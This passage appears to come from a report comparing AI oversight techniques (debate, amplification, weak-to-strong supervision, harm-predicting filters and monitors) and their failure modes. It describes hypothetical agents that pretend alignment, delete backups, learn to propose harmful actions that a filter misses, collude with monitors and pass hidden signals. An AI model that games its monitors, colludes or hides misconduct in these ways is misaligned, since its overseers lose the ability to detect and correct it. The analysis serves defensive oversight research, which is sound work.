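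| Does this condition defeat the technique? | Debate | Amplification | Weak-to-strong supervision | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the extra cost of safety | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Models learn early to pretend to be aligned | No | No | Yes | No |
| AI systems collude with one another | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
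| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehavior | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Good behavior in training generalizes badly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every condition that clearly defeats debate also defeats weak-to-strong supervision, so combining the two may help little when debate fails. Bad generalization is the only condition that defeats both debate and amplification. Dung and Mai favor combining debate with representation engineering, and by their verdicts bad generalization is also the only condition that defeats both of those. However, adding a technique that needs few resources doesn't reduce the resources debate needs, so that problem could remain too.

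Some combinations may also be hard to build. Dung and Mai say that debate and amplification assume a model learns its abilities and its good behavior in the same process, while current models learn most of their abilities in pretraining. The Scientist AI would need a different kind of training altogether.

Their verdict on pretended alignment seems to conflict with the first table, which gives debate little chance against an agent that behaves well only while assessed. They base that verdict on proofs that honest strategies win debates. But a model could argue honestly in every training debate and still delete the backups later, when it has no opponent. They classify that as bad generalization, which does defeat debate.

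Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and the verdicts in their table don't always match their text. They write that models trained by amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table lists neither as a problem for amplification. They also write that extreme capabilities would defeat the Scientist AI, but the table leaves this unclear. A yes-or-no verdict also gives no probability, so two techniques that share a failure condition might fail together in 5% of the cases where it holds, or in all of them.

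Their most important omission for a comparison with filters is monitoring. They assess the Scientist AI mainly as a safer kind of model to build, though they mention that it could guard other agents. The table therefore can't show how often a filter would catch what debate misses.

### Debate verdicts as harm labels

Debate and amplification could also improve the filter. A predictor needs to learn which past outcomes were harmful, and some records are ambiguous. Suppose an agent deleted old backups and nobody has needed them since. Two models could argue about whether the company lost anything of value, or a person could ask separate questions about legal duties, unique data and the chance of recovery. The verdict would become the training label for that record. Labeling happens before the filter goes into use, so it can take hours, and the debaters can use evidence that appeared after the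 action.

Even a good judge will produce many false "harmful" labels when harm is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recorded actions were harmful, and the judge correctly labels 90% of the harmful ones and 95% of the harmless ones. It will label 9 harmful actions and about 50 harmless ones "harmful", so only about 15% of those labels are right. A predictor trained as if these labels were all correct would learn to block far too many harmless actions.

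Contextualization, which Bengio and colleagues propose for the Scientist AI, is a partial remedy. A debate verdict would enter the data as a claim that a particular judge made on a particular date, and the predictor would have to infer from it and any other evidence whether the harm was real. Any verdicts about outcomes that the company later confirmed would also show how reliable the judge is. The predictor would have much less evidence for correcting the judge's errors on questions that no outcome settles.

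### A predictor that informs the judge

The predictor can also help debate and amplification. In a debate about whether the agent may delete a folder, the judge could receive the predictor's estimate that the database will become unrecoverable within a day. This would give the judge evidence that doesn't depend on how persuasively anyone argues. In amplification, the predictor could answer some of the smallest questions, such as whether a restore from the second site would work.

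The predictor's question should be fixed before the debate, because debaters who can choose its wording or supply the context can search for a version that gives an answer that suits them. The safety case from Bengio and colleagues doesn't cover such adversarial queries. The predictor's estimate may also sway the judge too much, so the judge could record a view before seeing it.

If the judge nearly always follows the predictor's estimate, training rewards the agent for actions that the predictor rates as safe, and the judge's verdict adds little to the predictor's score.

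### The predictor's score as a reward

A developer might use that score directly. The agent would lose reward in proportion to the predicted harm of its actions:

> choose θ to maximize E[ J(x, y) − λ × P(H = 1 | h, a) ]

Here the action a is part of the response y, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This penalty is attractive because the score is already available for every action and a person doesn't have to review anything. But an agent can raise this reward either by doing less harm or by finding actions whose harm the predictor underestimates.

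Suppose an agent proposes 10 harmful actions in every 10,000 and the filter misses 1% of them, so 0.1 get through on average. The developer then trains the agent against the filter's score, which removes nine of the ten harmful proposals. The one that remains is a kind the predictor wrongly rates as safe, because training penalized all the others.

| | Harmful proposals per 10,000 actions | Share the filter misses | Harmful actions that run |
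|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the score | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| After training on the score | 1 | 100% | 1 |

These invented numbers show how the agent can propose fewer harmful actions but cause more harm. The filter's records would look excellent because it would no longer block any harmful actions. Training on the score reduces harm only if it cuts the number of harmful proposals by a larger factor than it raises the filter's miss rate. Here it cuts the proposals by a factor of 10 and raises the miss rate by a factor of 100.

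Shah and colleagues advise developers to consider not training on the monitor's output, because the model might hide its bad behavior instead of dropping it. More generally, they recommend using different techniques to train a model and to check it afterwards. If developers plan to look for deception in a model's internal activity after training, they should probably not give the judge the same tools during training.

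Consequence invariance, the rule that Bengio and colleagues set for training the predictor, doesn't apply to agents. Another developer could still reward an agent for getting low harm scores from that predictor. Such training would amount to a systematic search for queries that the predictor gets wrong.

Even if the filter's score is left out of the reward formula, running the filter during training penalizes the agent for every block that leaves a task unfinished. To keep the filter separate, developers could have it record verdicts in a sandbox without blocking anything, and keep those verdicts out of the reward. They would also have to avoid choosing the version of the agent with the fewest block verdicts, because that version may just be the best at avoiding detection.

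Developers could also train with one predictor and keep a different one for deployment. How well this works depends on how much their errors overlap. If the second predictor shares half of the first one's blind spots, it lets through half of the harmful actions that remain in the example, or 0.5 in 10,000. This is better than using the same predictor twice, but still five times the original rate. Since Yang found a large overlap between language models, developers shouldn't assume that a second model is enough.

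Lu and Bengio suggest a monitor that the agent cannot observe or influence. It receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel and reports to a person or a separate control system. This makes it harder for the agent to learn what the monitor flags. But the monitor doesn't intervene, so its report may come too late to prevent an irreversible deletion. It works best alongside a filter that can intervene.

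Strict separation also has a drawback, because the agent will keep proposing the same harmful actions if developers never use what the filter finds. As a compromise, people can investigate the blocked actions and correct their causes, such as a training task that rewards an agent for breaking out of its limits. The correction then addresses a cause that people understand, and the agent doesn't receive the filter's score. Developers would still need new tests, because repeated corrections can gradually fit the agent to the filter.

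### Debate while the agent waits

Debate is a training scheme only because its verdict is used to update the model's parameters. If the verdict instead decides whether an action runs, debate becomes part of a filter. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person reviewing one model's answer in ordinary use is already taking part in what is called consultancy, which is debate without the opponent.

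Under one proposal, the reviewer accepts a claim only after it passes a fixed number of checks, and rejects it as soon as one fails. For example, a false claim might pass each check with probability at most 0.5, regardless of the earlier results, while a true claim passes with probability 0.98.

| Checks required | Chance of accepting a false claim | Chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
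| 1 | at most 50% | 98% |
| 5 | at most 3.1% | 90% |
| 10 | at most 0.1% | 82% |

Adding checks, like lowering the harm threshold, reduces misses but increases false alarms. The limit on false claims holds however well the model argues, but someone has to show that the 50% figure is correct for the task. A random check of a schedule has a known chance of finding a conflict, while there is no such known chance for a question about whether a storage plan is wise. Zhang and colleagues tested a related procedure only with language models in both roles. The accepted answers were more accurate than the rest for some tasks and pairs of models, but not for others.

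Time is the main obstacle to debating every action. If each debate takes one minute, debating 10,000 actions takes about 167 hours. Shah and colleagues would therefore have a monitor that uses little compute check every action and forward only suspicious or unclear cases to a stronger system, such as a debate. If the monitor forwards 1% of the actions, the debates take 1 hour and 40 minutes. The monitor has to forward cases when in doubt, because a harmful action that it clears never reaches the debate. Auto mode's fast stage works the same way but forwards cases to a reasoning model instead of a debate.

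*No Action Without a NOD* (2026) includes a simpler comparison method for customer-service agents, which it calls a debate baseline. The system samples three possible actions, and a language model picks the one that is safest, most accurate and most consistent with company policy. The model receives the conversation and the three actions but no arguments about them, so the method lacks the exchange that debate theory depends on. The model also has to choose one of the three even if all are harmful, while a filter built on debate would need the option to reject them all.

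Debaters at deployment may also be copies of the agent under review. If the agent is misaligned, its opponent may be too, and could stay silent about a harmful action. Shah and colleagues discuss this risk of collusion for monitors in general, and note that a colluding monitor has to stay silent almost every time. If each bad action has an independent 50% chance of going unreported, the agent has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking ten such actions without a report.

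Developers can make collusion harder by rewording the agent's output before the monitor receives it and removing irrelevant details, which could carry hidden signals. They can also insert artificial bad actions to test whether the monitor reports them, but this works only if the monitor can't distinguish them from real ones.

It is also possible to keep an agent fixed and train the layer around it. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati train one policy to decide whether the agent should act alone or ask for help, and another to decide when the overseer should step in. They describe debate and amplification as ways to improve supervision, whereas their method decides where to use a limited amount of it. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the overseer knew nothing about the goal and only chose random moves that avoided immediate danger, but the two policies still learned to reach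 the goal without touching the lava. However, the overseer can step in only when the first policy asks for help, so if that policy fails to ask when it should, the agent can still act unchecked.
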